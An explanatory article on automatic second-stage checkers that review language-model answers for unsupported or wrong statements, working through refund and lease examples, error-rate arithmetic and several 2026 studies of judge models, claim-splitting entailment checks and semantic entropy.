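# Automatic second-stage checking of language model answers for accuracy

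## What is a second-stage checker, and why is one used?

A second-stage checker is an automatic system that examines a language model's finished answer and flags, corrects or withholds anything that seems wrong. A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, with each piece a likely continuation of the text before it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. The text these models produce is nearly always fluent and mostly right, but the wrong sentences read as smoothly as the correct ones.

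The model that writes the answer is the generator. The checker can be a second language model, or the generator itself, called again with an instruction to look for mistakes. It can also be a classifier (a smaller model that only sorts statements into categories such as "supported" and "unsupported") or an ordinary program, such as one that runs a piece of code to see whether it works. A flag is a checker's verdict that an answer or a single statement is probably wrong. Some checkers also write a critique, a comment that names the specific flaw.

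### From question to verdict

Suppose a tenant uploads a lease and asks how much notice to give before moving out. The generator drafts three sentences: the notice period is two months, notice must be in writing, and the landlord has to return the deposit within 14 days. The lease requires two months' written notice but gives no deadline for returning the deposit.

An ordinary chatbot would show the tenant this draft immediately. A two-stage system first sends the draft and the lease to the checker, which compares each sentence with the lease, passes the first two and flags the third. Depending on the developer's choice, the tenant might then see the full answer with a warning beside the third sentence, or a version without that sentence.

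The flagged sentence may still be true, since local law could well set a 14-day limit. It is an unsupported statement, meaning that the source given to the model does not back it. Much automatic checking tests only for support, because the source is available but the facts needed to judge truth often aren't.

Microsoft offers a system of this general kind in Researcher, the part of its Copilot assistant that writes research reports. With the Critique option, one of OpenAI's GPT models drafts the report. Anthropic's Claude then reviews the draft before delivery to improve its structure and completeness and to make sure that clear citations support its key statements. A Microsoft employee posting as gauravanand (2026) wrote in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* that the design "separates generation from evaluation". Customers need to join an early-access programme to use Critique.

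Checking answers in use differs from both testing a model before release and training it. A tester gives the model a fixed set of questions, usually with known answers, and reports a score, such as 8 percent wrong. The score helps a buyer choose between models, but it can't be used to tell which future answers will be wrong. A second-stage checker has to judge one particular answer while a user waits, usually with no known answer to compare it with. In training, the developer changes the generator itself and can use a checker's verdicts to guide the change. A checker in use doesn't change the generator, so the same mistake can recur. One piece of software may do several of these jobs, which is partly why people confuse them.

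### Why answers still need a check

A second stage is used because the first stage still makes errors. Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, runs a public leaderboard on which models summarise documents and an automatic detector looks for content that the document does not support. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that, on the table of 22 October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates of unsupported content between 6.5 and 19.2 percent. Summarising is a favourable setting for a model because everything it needs is in the document, which is not the case when it answers from memory.

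Newer models have not obviously solved the problem. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a rate of 5.6 percent, lower than all four of the newest models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1 percent, compared with 7.0 percent for its older Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures should be read with some care. Hobbs and Hinson have an interest in the problem because they founded the company that sells GauntletScore, a checker, though the numbers are Vectara's. Vectara has also replaced its original leaderboard with what it calls a "more granular" one, so rates from the old version are not comparable with those of October 2026. And performance on a single summarising task is weak evidence of how good a model is at anything else.

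Some of these errors reach court filings. According to Hobbs and Hinson, a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin held 2,292 court cases involving fabricated or suspect AI content, from more than 40 countries, by November 2026. In one case they describe, *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a US federal court sanctioned three attorneys after eight of nine citations from their firm's AI tool turned out to be fictitious. In September 2026, the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit proposed that a human should verify the authorities, quotations and citations in any filing prepared with generative AI.

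Human reviewers miss many errors, although human review is the obvious remedy and is hard to argue against for a court filing. For *Using AI You Don't Trust* (2026), Databox surveyed just over 100 business users and showed them an AI-written business summary containing three real errors, along with the underlying data. Only 5 percent found all three errors, a quarter found none, and 28 percent identified at least one "error" that was not there. The exact percentages deserve little weight because the sample is small and Databox sells analytics software. However, the respondents knew to look for problems, which most readers of a fluent report can't be expected to do.

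Volume is another reason to use an automatic checker, which at least runs every time. Hobbs and Hinson give an example from their own firm, where an AI-drafted message credited an attorney with winning an appellate decision that he had only written about. The sentence read naturally and went out unchecked, and their engine flagged it afterwards.

Many businesses have improvised their own version of second-stage checking. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) describes research by the survey company GWI, which found UK business leaders using one AI to fact-check another. AI was an everyday tool for 81 percent of them, and 56 percent had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading. Financial losses as a result were reported by 26 percent. The survey does not establish whether a second AI had checked those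 insights beforehand, so its figures don't measure how often cross-checking fails.

Databox found the same habit among its respondents. In the previous 30 days, 37 percent had put the same question to a different AI, the most common form of verification, and 23 percent had gone back to the source data and recalculated the number. Asking a second model the same question is a weaker procedure than the one in the lease example, because the user still has to choose between the two answers if they differ. A second-stage checker examines the first answer instead of producing another one.

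### Why a check might work, and why it might not

The argument for using one fallible model to catch another's errors is that recognising an error can be easier than avoiding one. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a fair amount of trial and error, but confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication.

Something similar holds for prose. A generator has to get every statement right in one pass. If an answer contains 20 statements and each independently has a 99 percent chance of being correct, the chance that the whole answer is correct is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82 percent, so nearly one answer in five contains an error. A checker can take the 20 statements one at a time and use as much computation on each as the generator used on the whole paragraph. It can also read the finished text, whereas the generator had to write its first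 sentence before the rest existed.

A result in Hobbs and Hinson fits the account that checking is easier because the task is narrower. Their engine asks several models, called readers, questions about each part of a statement. On a set of news summaries, it gave the right verdict on 15 statements that one of those readers had got wrong when judging each statement whole. In eight of the 15, the engine succeeded because it read a multi-sentence summary one sentence at a time, which isolated a single wrong detail. The count is small, and it comes from people who sell the engine.

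Checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. A checker with no source to consult has to know the fact itself, so its task is hardly simpler than the generator's. To notice that an answer leaves out something important, a checker has to work out what a complete answer would contain, which is close to writing one. Experiments are needed to measure how much easier checking is than producing for language models, and Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in 2022 when they trained models to write critiques.

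The main reason to doubt second-stage checking is that developers train their models on overlapping collections of text, much of it from the web. If a wrong date appears on hundreds of pages, the generator may repeat it and the checker may accept it. This is false agreement, in which two models accept the same false statement. The checker flags nothing, so the result looks the same as a successful check.

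Databox overstates the objection as a general claim when it dismisses the second AI's number as the product of "the same training corpus and the same hallucination class". Companies do not all train on identical text, and Databox did not test how often two models make the same mistake. It does report that respondents who usually went back to the source data caught nearly three times as many of the planted errors as those who usually asked another AI. But people who recalculate figures by hand are probably more careful readers to begin with, which may explain some of the difference. Only tests of specific models can show how much their mistakes overlap in practice and whether a checker from a different developer helps.

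### The four outcomes of a check

Any checker's verdict has four possible outcomes. It can flag a wrong answer (a correct flag) or pass it (a missed error), and it can flag a correct answer (a false flag) or pass it (a correct pass).

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong. The prevalence, or share of answers that are wrong before any checking, is therefore 10 percent, which is within the range on Vectara's leaderboard. The checker in this example catches 80 percent of the wrong answers (its detection rate) and wrongly flags 10 percent of the correct ones (its false alarm rate).

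| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 80 correct flags | 20 missed errors | 100 |
| Correct answers | 90 false flags | 810 correct passes | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Without the checker, one answer in ten reaching the user is wrong. With it, 20 of the 830 passed answers are wrong, or 2.4 percent. In general, with prevalence *p*, detection rate *d* and false alarm rate *f*, the error rate among passed answers is

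*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

When most answers are correct to begin with, the error rate among passed answers depends mainly on the detection rate. If the checker in the example raised no false alarms, that error rate would only fall from 2.4 to 2.2 percent. If the checker's detection rate dropped from 80 to 60 percent, the error rate would nearly double, to 4.7 percent.

Of the 170 flags, 90 are false alarms, so the checker's precision (the share of flags that point to a real error) is only 47 percent. Precision falls further as errors become rarer. Counting flags would also overstate the generator's error rate, giving 17 percent when the true rate is 10 percent. Leaderboards that rely on automatic detectors, such as Vectara's, can similarly overstate or understate error rates, depending on the detector.

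The rates in the example are slightly better than those of a strong checker in late 2026. Hobbs and Hinson tested GauntletScore on LLM-AggreFact, a public collection of 29,320 statements that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a given document. Averaged over the collection's eleven datasets, it caught 77.2 percent of the unsupported statements and passed 81.9 percent of the supported ones, a false alarm rate of 18.1 percent. Applied to 1,000 items with 100 errors, those rates would give about 77 correct flags, 163 false flags and 23 missed errors, and 3.0 percent of the passed items would be wrong. One of GauntletScore's readers, used alone, caught fewer unsupported statements (66.6 percent) but passed more supported ones (89.1 percent). In the same example, it would give about 98 false flags and 33 missed errors, and 4.0 percent of the passed items would be wrong.

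So the stricter system lets through about ten fewer errors but raises about 65 more false flags. Which system is better depends on how serious a missed error would be and who has to deal with the flags. These figures are averages, and results vary a lot between datasets. GauntletScore caught 92.7 percent of the unsupported statements in a dataset drawn from Wikipedia, but only 57.9 percent in a dataset of news summaries.

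The fall from 10 to 2.4 percent describes only the answers that get through. The checker withholds 80 wrong answers without correcting them, and it also withholds 90 correct ones, so the user receives 810 correct answers instead of 900. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* (2026) describes a benchmark of six such safeguards, with similar results. Voting (running the model several times and taking the most common answer) and self-correction failed to recover accuracy and only withheld doubtful records. InfoQ therefore advises developers to prioritize yield, the share of usable output that remains, over raw accuracy. To give the user correct versions of the withheld answers, a person or a model has to rewrite them, which can introduce new errors.

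## How is a second-stage checker set up?

A developer adding a second stage must decide what information the checker receives, how much of the answer it checks at once, what it returns, which answers it checks, and what happens after it flags a problem. This section uses one example to illustrate all five decisions. A customer asks an online shop whether they can return an unopened coffee grinder bought 40 days ago. The generator drafts three sentences: yes, the customer can return it; the shop refunds unopened items within 60 days of purchase; and the refund will go to the card used to pay. The shop's policy allows only 30 days, so the second sentence is wrong, and so is the first, which depends on it. The third matches the policy.

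### What the checker sees

The smallest possible input is the answer alone. Judged that way, the draft looks fine, because sixty days is a plausible refund period and the three sentences agree with one another. With only the answer, a checker can catch contradictions, faulty arithmetic and mistakes about facts its model learned in training, which are unlikely to include one shop's refund terms. The customer's question adds that the purchase was 40 days ago, so the length of the refund period matters, but the checker still needs the shop's current policy to know the right period. If the shop shortened its refund period last year and the search step gives both models the old page, the checker will find the draft fully supported.

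The developer can also show the checker the whole conversation that led to the draft. The conversation may include relevant facts, such as an employee's earlier promise of an extension. It may also mislead the checker. If the customer wrote that the website mentions 60 days, the checker could accept the figure because of that claim, as the generator did.

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested how much the conversation matters. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work (Python functions, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), and Song planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions. F1 in the table below is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, so it is high only when both of those are high.

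| What the reviewer saw | Detection rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only, new session | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Full conversation, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Original request and answer, new session | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Full conversation, second review after a first | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

Only the difference between the top and bottom rows is statistically significant. A fresh session given only the answer beat a second review in the old conversation (p = 0.004). Its lead over a single review in the old conversation could easily be chance (p = 0.26), and its lead over a reviewer that was also given the request narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). The first version of the paper presented all three advantages as real. Song later dropped one run because there was no way to confirm that its records were unedited model output, and without that run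 two of the three advantages were no longer significant.

The absolute scores are low, partly because of how they were calculated. A program matched each finding to the planted errors by location and shared keywords, so a genuine flaw that Song had not planted would count as a false alarm if a reviewer reported it.

Song attributes the pattern to the conversation anchoring the model to its own earlier decisions and burying the answer in a much longer text, but the experiment did not measure either effect directly. More surprisingly, the request did not help. Reviewers who saw it caught 13 percent of the planted cases of missing functionality, compared with 19 percent for reviewers who saw only the answer, although Song did not test this difference. Song's October 2026 follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, ran three reviewers from other developers with and without the request. Withholding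 the request raised F1 by 2.2 and 3.0 points for two Gemini 2.5 models and lowered it by 0.2 points for GPT-5.4. Song did not test these differences either, and the pattern changes depending on how failed sessions are treated.

So there is some reason not to show the checker the generator's conversation, and little evidence either way on whether to show it the request. None of Song's reviewers had a reference document to check the work against. In the refund case, the checker needs the reference document to judge the answer, and it also needs the question, because only the question contains the 40 days.

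### The whole answer or each statement

A checker that judges the refund draft as a whole returns one verdict for all three sentences, which can be correct without identifying where the problem is. Checking each statement separately allows the checker to flag the refund period and pass the sentence about the card.

Checkers that judge each statement separately usually need the surrounding text as well. The policy alone can't show whether "Yes, you can return it" is correct, because that depends on the date of purchase. A checker that gets each sentence with the policy, but without the question, may flag only the second sentence. If the system then deletes that sentence, the customer still receives the "yes" but not the return period that would have exposed the mistake.

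False alarms also add up. Suppose a checker wrongly flags 5 percent of correct statements, independently of one another. The chance that a fully correct answer with *n* statements gets at least one flag is

1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is 14 percent for three statements and 64 percent for 20. A shop that held back every message with a flagged sentence might tolerate the first figure. A developer of research reports could hardly tolerate the second, and would do better to mark individual sentences and deliver the rest.

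A third method is to check the draft against a list of requirements. If the policy requires staff to mention that returns need a receipt and the draft leaves this out, the other two methods might miss the omission because no sentence in the draft is about receipts. A list would include the requirement as a separate item, so the checker would look for it specifically. Someone has to write the list first or have a model extract it from the policy.

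### What the checker returns

For the refund draft, the checker's shortest useful output is "wrong". It can instead give a score, such as a 93 percent probability of error, which lets the developer decide later how high the score must be before the system acts on it. In a critique, the checker would point out that the draft gives 60 days where the policy allows 30, so a purchase made 40 days ago does not qualify. An employee can confirm this in seconds. The checker can also return a corrected message, which saves the most work, but people can't see where it disagreed with the draft unless the system keeps the original.

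Microsoft's Critique, the option in Researcher that has Claude review a GPT model's draft, takes the last route. Claude checks whether the sources are reputable and suit the subject, whether the report fully covers what the user asked, and whether each key claim has a precise citation to a reliable source. It then produces an improved report. According to gauravanand, the aim is to strengthen the report "without turning the reviewer into a second author", but a reviewer that writes the final version can change anything in it.

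Microsoft announced Critique in March 2026. According to Microsoft's help page, a customer's administrator has to allow Anthropic's models before staff can use Critique. In August, Microsoft's (2026) public roadmap still listed the product as in development, with general release planned for December.

The main evidence for Critique is a result on DRACO, a benchmark for research reports. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, who work at Perplexity and Harvard, built it from 100 tasks based on real requests to Perplexity's research tool. Experts wrote marking criteria for each task, 39 on average, and gave each criterion a weight. A language model acting as judge decides whether the report meets each one. The score is

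100 × (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all positive weights),

with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 100. Some criteria describe faults and carry negative weights, so a report that "meets" them loses points.

Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points higher than the best system in the DRACO paper, Perplexity Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 50.4. This comparison doesn't isolate the reviewer's contribution, because Perplexity's product has its own search tools, instructions and models, and Researcher might have scored higher even without review.

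Microsoft also ran a more useful test, comparing Critique with the ordinary single-model Researcher under the same judge. The review stage added 3.33 points for breadth and depth of analysis, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy. Citation quality improved too, and all four gains were statistically significant. The gain was significant in eight of ten subject domains, but not for academic questions or searches for a single hard-to-find fact. If these figures are on the same 100-point scale as the total, the reviewer accounts for roughly 3 points, less than half of the headline number. The test doesn't show that a second company's model is needed, because Microsoft did not report a version in which GPT reviewed its own draft.

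DRACO has about 20.5 criteria per task for factual accuracy, of which 20.1 reward stating an expected fact correctly and only 0.4 penalise a false statement. A report can therefore gain accuracy points by including more of the expected facts, and it loses no points for a false statement that no criterion mentions. gauravanand takes the accuracy gain as a sign that Critique is challenging weak claims, but it could just as well come from adding missing facts, which fits with the larger gain for breadth and depth.

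The choice of judge also affects the scores. Microsoft used GPT-5.2, the strictest of the three judges that Zhong and colleagues tried. The Perplexity system that scored 50.4 with GPT-5.2 scored 70.5 with Gemini 3 Pro and 75.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The ranking of systems was stable across judges, so Critique may well still lead under another judge, but there is no reason to expect its lead to be exactly 7 points.

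### Which answers the checker examines

Researcher applies Critique to every report for which the user selects it. A shop that sends 10,000 messages a day may not want to pay for a second model call on each one or make every customer wait for it. It could check a random sample, which gives a good estimate of the error rate but protects only the customers whose messages are sampled. Or it could check only messages that mention a number of days or a sum of money.

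Any such filter limits how many wrong messages the system can catch. If 70 percent of the wrong messages get through the filter, and the checker flags 80 percent of those, the system catches 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 percent of them.

The filter can also leave one kind of error unchecked. If the shop checks only messages that grant a refund, since those cost it money, the checker might stop the wrong "yes" on day 40 but would not check the wrong refusal on day 25.

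In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline of this kind for labelling text. They applied it to 3,149 emails in which members of the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that oversees open-source software, discuss whether new projects are ready to leave probation. GPT-4o processed each email six times, once for each label, such as "Mentor Engagement" or "Policy Compliance". Each time it output whether the label applied and a short reason.

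One of the researchers then audited 60 applied labels of each kind and found that between 8 and 53 percent were wrong, depending on the kind. The team kept the two most accurate labels as they were and built a second stage for the other four. A separate call to GPT-4o receives the email, the label's definition and the first call's reason for applying it, then confirms or vetoes the label. It returns a short explanation, a true-or-false verdict and the type of error.

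The two error types come from the audit. In a misinterpretation, the email doesn't fit the label's definition, for example when "Mentor Engagement" is attached to an email whose writer merely mentions being a mentor. In meta-discussion, the writer debates a criterion instead of applying it, for example by arguing about whether a rule is Apache policy without saying whether the project complies with it.

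An email can support a label for several reasons, so the instructions allow a veto only if none of the reasons holds. Dunivin and colleagues had to state this rule twice in the prompt because the model tended to veto a label as soon as it found one bad reason, but the model still sometimes did this.

The published rates for the 60 audited labels of each kind translate into these counts:

| Label | False labels before the check | Vetoes | Correct vetoes | False labels left | Valid labels removed |
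|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor Engagement | 32 | 34 | 27 | 5 | 7 |
| Technical and Market | 28 | 23 | 21 | 7 | 2 |
| Cultural Alignment | 16 | 15 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Policy Compliance | 12 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 88 | 79 | 67 | 21 | 12 |

Before the check, 37 percent of the 240 labels were false. The second stage kept 161 labels, of which 13 percent were false. It also removed 12 valid labels. Seven of these were for Mentor Engagement, which lost a quarter of its valid labels. These results probably overstate the checker's accuracy somewhat, because the error types came from the same audited passages used to test it.

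The team then used a new random sample of 150 emails to estimate how the full pipeline performs on ordinary emails. F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.79 for Mentor Engagement and from 0.52 to 0.69 for Technical and Market. For the other two labels, it started at 0.83 and rose by 0.05 and 0.04. The two larger gains are less certain because those labels apply to only 4 or 5 percent of emails. A sample of 150 contains too few of these emails, so the estimates again rely on the audited passages.

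Both stages used the same model with the same settings. The improvement came from asking a narrower question in the second stage, with instructions that a person had written after reading the first stage's mistakes.

The second stage checks only labels that the first stage applied, so it can remove a false label but can't add a missing one. If the first stage overlooks an email about mentors, the email stays unlabelled. Dunivin and colleagues accept this because it saves money (only 15 percent of cases had a label to check) and because any given label doesn't apply to most emails. They suggest having the first stage apply labels generously, so that it misses fewer, and letting the second remove the false ones. Where labels are common, they propose drawing a small sample of unlabelled emails and estimating how many deserved the label. If that share is appreciable, the checker should also check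 the unlabelled cases and add a label wherever it finds one valid reason. The shop could do the same with its refusals.

### What a flag triggers

Suppose the checker has flagged the refund draft. The shop can still send it with a warning, but then the customer has to look up the policy. It can hold the draft back and send a standard apology, which is safe but doesn't help the customer. Or it can pass the draft to an employee, who might need half a minute to handle it if the checker provides a critique that cites the policy. At the flag rate in the earlier example, 170 per 1,000 answers, a shop with 10,000 messages a day would still need about 14 hours of staff time daily.

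The remaining option is to have a model rewrite the message. Only a rewrite gives the customer a correct answer immediately without an employee.

How much a rewrite helps depends heavily on the information it is based on. In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three models revised their reports on 50 DRACO tasks. Without outside diagnosis, their scores changed by +2.4, +0.1 and −0.5 points. With feedback derived from the marking criteria, their scores rose by 8 to 15 points. No checker in real use has the marking criteria, so these larger gains are close to a best case. For most businesses, the closest equivalent will be something like a shop's written policy.

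Even the well-informed rewrites failed 13 to 17 percent of the criteria that the first drafts had met, and in a further round one model lost 24 percent. The system rewrote every report from scratch, which gave it many chances to drop something correct.

*Compile, Don't Memorize* (Qi, Hu and colleagues, September 2026) describes a more cautious design for long documents full of rules, called the Context Compilation Architecture. A model first reads the document and turns it into a structured list of rules. Further calls write small Python programs for the rules that code can check, such as a required phrase or a word limit. The generator then drafts its answer using the list of rules, and the programs check the draft. If they find two or more violations, the model receives its draft and a list of the violations, with an instruction to fix those and change nothing else. A draft with one violation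 or none goes out unchanged.

The threshold is two so that a single mistaken hit does not trigger a correction. Qi and colleagues worry a good deal about false alarms, because a model told to fix a non-existent fault may spoil a correct answer. In the prompt for writing the programs, they call false positives "catastrophic" and say to skip any rule that leaves room for doubt.

Running a correction only when at least two tests fire can prevent most needless corrections, but it can also leave most single errors uncorrected. Suppose there are 15 rule tests and each has a 2 percent chance of firing wrongly, independently of the others. At least one would fire on 26 percent of fully correct drafts, but two or more would fire on only 3.5 percent. Now suppose a draft has exactly one real error, which its test always detects. A correction runs only if at least one of the other 14 tests fires wrongly,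 which happens 25 percent of the time. The other 75 percent of such drafts go out with the detected error still in them.

The refund draft would probably be among them. A program can easily compare "60 days" with the 30 in the policy and count one violation. The wrong "yes" is harder to test with code because it depends on the customer's purchase date. If the program finds no second violation, the shop sends the message unchanged.

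Requiring two violations before correcting an answer also fits poorly with CL-bench, the benchmark that Qi and colleagues used. It has 1,899 tasks, each with a long document, a question and 5 to 20 criteria. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion, so one real violation of a graded rule is enough to fail. In one of their examples, a model has to route food-safety problems to the right experts under a system of priorities. The first step extracted 24 rules, 15 of them testable by code. The draft broke two, just enough to trigger the correction, and the corrected answer passed. Qi and colleagues tested the system with and without the correction step but didn't compare a threshold of two with a threshold of one.

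With the model Kimi K2.5, the full design passed 406 tasks, compared with 292 for plain prompting. Most of the gain came before the second stage, since the system still passed 382 tasks without the correction step. That step ran on about 62 percent of tasks, or some 1,170, for a net gain of 24 passes. It used about 11,000 extra tokens (the short pieces of text by which developers pay for model use) per task on average, nearly as many as plain prompting used in total.

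Even the 24 may partly be noise. Qi and colleagues also compared a version that ran the test programs but ignored the results with one that did not run them. The two versions differed by ten passes, even though the programs could not have affected any answer.

The full design works best on material similar to a refund policy. It raised the pass rate on legal and regulatory tasks by about 21 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, but lowered it on finance tasks by 9 to 14 points.

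Qi and colleagues write that their correction step "can only add verified improvement", but the procedure they describe doesn't guarantee this. The system keeps any corrected text that isn't empty, without rerunning the test programs. Rerunning them would take little compute, since they need no model call, but it would miss some errors. For example, if the shop's system did correct the refund draft, the smallest edit would be to change 60 to 30. The message would then tell the customer that a grinder bought 40 days ago can be returned under a 30-day limit. The program that compares the number with the policy would pass that message. To find the contradiction, a checker would have to read the question and the whole answer together.

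## How does a checker decide whether a statement is right?

Checkers use five main methods. They can get a judgement from a language model, compare each statement with a source text, ask the generator the same question several times, apply rules or formal logic, or read signals from inside a model. Many systems combine two or more of these.

### A language model as judge

The simplest checker is a language model given a prompt such as "Does this answer contain a factual error?" It reads the answer, with a source document if there is one, and returns a verdict, a score or a critique. An off-the-shelf model needs no further training and can attempt any subject.

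The wording of the checker's instruction matters a great deal. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three language models each rated 2,800 explanations of denied requests. Each request had failed for more than one reason, so an explanation could name a true reason and still mislead, because a person who fixed only that problem would be refused again.

The judges gave 84 to 89 percent of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5 for whether the stated reasons were true. AUROC is a common measure of how well such ratings separate good answers from bad ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen good answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Here an explanation counted as good if its advice would get the request allowed, and the correctness ratings reached an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.62. In the same prompt, the judges also had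 to say whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request allowed. On that question, GPT-6 Luna reached 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67.

The comparison is a little unfair to the correctness question, since an answer that names one of two true reasons is correct, though incomplete. But the ratings were also barely related to the paper's separate measure of fidelity (0.54 to 0.56). For the coffee grinder, a developer would probably do better to ask "Does the policy allow this customer to return this item today?" than "Is this message correct?"

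A judge also does much better when it has something to compare the answer against. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports a favourable case, in which the judge had the official answer to each question when it marked GPT-4o's answers about statutes. The judge agreed with human raters on 88.3 percent of the answers. It caught 97 percent of the answers that the humans called wrong, but it also rejected 15 percent of the correct ones, sometimes because an answer was consistent with the official one but less specific.

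A checker in use has no official answer to compare a statement with, and a judge without a source typically errs by accepting a well-written falsehood. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proposes a partial remedy. The judge first relies on its own knowledge, and the system accepts the verdict if confidence is high. Otherwise, the judge can search the web, and the system can withhold a verdict.

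### Splitting the answer and comparing it with a source

Suppose the assistant in the lease example had written: "You must give two months' notice in writing. The landlord has to return your deposit within 14 days and may deduct the cost of repairs." A language model can split these two sentences into four statements:

1. The tenant must give two months' notice.
2. The tenant must give notice in writing.
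3. The landlord must return the tenant's deposit within 14 days.
4. The landlord may deduct the cost of repairs from the tenant's deposit.

The fourth statement comes from a half of the sentence that mentions neither the landlord nor the deposit, so the model has to fill in both before anyone can check it.

The checker then tests each statement for entailment. A source entails a statement if anyone who accepts the source must also accept the statement. It contradicts the statement if the two can't both be true, and it is neutral if it does neither. The lease entails statements 1 and 2. If the assistant had written "one month" instead, the lease would contradict the answer. The lease is neutral on statement 3 because it gives no deadline for the deposit. Citation checkers apply the same test to the page that an answer cites.

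Elicit's *Factored Verification*, from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 2, provides some early evidence for splitting a text into claims. When GPT-4 criticised its own summary as a whole and then revised it, the number of unsupported claims rose by 37 percent. When the system checked claims one at a time, and left the summary alone if it found no error, the number fell by 35 percent on average across three models. As a checker, GPT-4 overestimated the number of unsupported claims by about half.

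Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, describe a cheap system of this kind called HallDetect, which runs on a single consumer graphics card. A small language model copies out the answer's claims. A program cuts the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, so that each claim meets both the whole document and single sentences from it. For every pairing of a claim with a piece, a classifier estimates the probability of entailment, contradiction and neutrality. The score of a claim is

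(highest probability of entailment in any piece) − (highest probability of contradiction in any piece).

Oukelmoun and colleagues illustrate this with a news story in which a mayor praises a transit plan and a council member votes against it. Their probabilities are made up but realistic.

| Claim in the summary | Best support | Strongest contradiction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council approved $4.2 million for light rail | 0.93 | 0.04 | +0.89 |
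| The mayor opposed the expansion | 0.18 | 0.86 | −0.68 |
| The stations will have underground parking | 0.06 | 0.21 | −0.15 |

HallDetect flags the whole answer if any claim scores zero or below. If all the scores are positive, it takes their geometric mean and flags the answer when the mean is 0.5 or lower.

Splitting an answer into claims is supposed to stop correct statements from hiding a bad one, but taking the geometric mean of the scores partly undoes this in longer answers. A claim that the source never mentions may score just above zero, say 0.01. If the answer has two other claims that each score 0.9, the mean is 0.20 and HallDetect flags the answer. If it has nine others, the mean is 0.57 and the answer passes.

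On a benchmark of news summaries, HallDetect caught 96 to 100 percent of the faulty summaries, and 58 to 64 percent of its flags were right, depending on which small model extracted the claims. The same classifier, given each summary and article whole, caught only 52 percent, but 83 percent of its flags were right. This comparison changes two things at once, since the whole-text version neither splits the summary nor cuts up the article. On summaries of dialogue, at most 22 percent of HallDetect's flags were right. Oukelmoun and colleagues name pronouns as the main bottleneck. If the text that identifies "she" ends up in a different piece, the classifier may report a contradiction that isn't there.

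GauntletScore, the commercial checker from Hobbs and Hinson, uses a fixed rule to combine its models' answers about each part of a statement. It starts from even odds that the statement is supported, and each answer multiplies the odds by a factor with a fixed cap. With hypothetical factors of 4 and 3, two favourable answers would raise the odds to 12 to 1, a probability of 92 percent. Answers that rest on the same evidence count only once. Two inexpensive models check every statement, and if both find it supported with high confidence, the checker stops there. This settled 20 percent of the statements in the benchmark, and the verdict was right for 98.7 percent of those. For the rest, the checker uses a slower frontier model. A contradiction counts only if two of the models agree on it.

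The engine's balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact was 79.51 percent in November 2026. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of supported statements that the engine passes. The best published alternative scored 79.45 percent, well within the engine's margin of error (78.47 to 80.53).

On a sample of 2,992 statements, the frontier model alone scored 79.63 when it read each statement once against its document. The full engine scored 80.00, a difference that could easily be chance. So on this benchmark there is no clear evidence that the splitting, the odds and the voting make the verdicts more accurate than one reading by a strong model. They do record which part of a statement failed and which passage was responsible, and the engine has a larger advantage over the cheaper models. In news summaries, one of the cheaper models caught only 37 percent of the unsupported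 statements, while the engine caught 58 percent.

Splitting also tends to make a checker too strict. GauntletScore passed 71 percent of the supported statements from Wikipedia, while the same inexpensive model without GauntletScore passed 88 percent. Hobbs and Hinson had AI agents sort a sample of the wrongly rejected statements, and the agents mostly found fair paraphrases or statements that included a trivial detail not in the source. Entailment checks also can't detect errors in the source itself.

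### Asking the generator again

A checker can also work without a source, by looking at how much the generator's answers vary. Language models usually choose each piece of text partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another's Lies?* gives the example of a chatbot that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris in three differently worded answers and in Rome in another. The Rome answer is probably wrong because it disagrees with the rest.

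Because wording varies even when the meaning doesn't, the checker first has to group the answers by meaning. In a common version of the test, two answers belong together if each entails the other. The checker then calculates the semantic entropy, a measure that Jannik Kossen of the University of Oxford and colleagues tested in *Nature*:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*),

where *p*(*c*) is the share of answers in group *c* and the sum runs over all groups. If ten answers all mean the same thing, there is one group with a share of 1, and *H* = 0. If they fall into groups of five, three and two, then

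*H* = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03.

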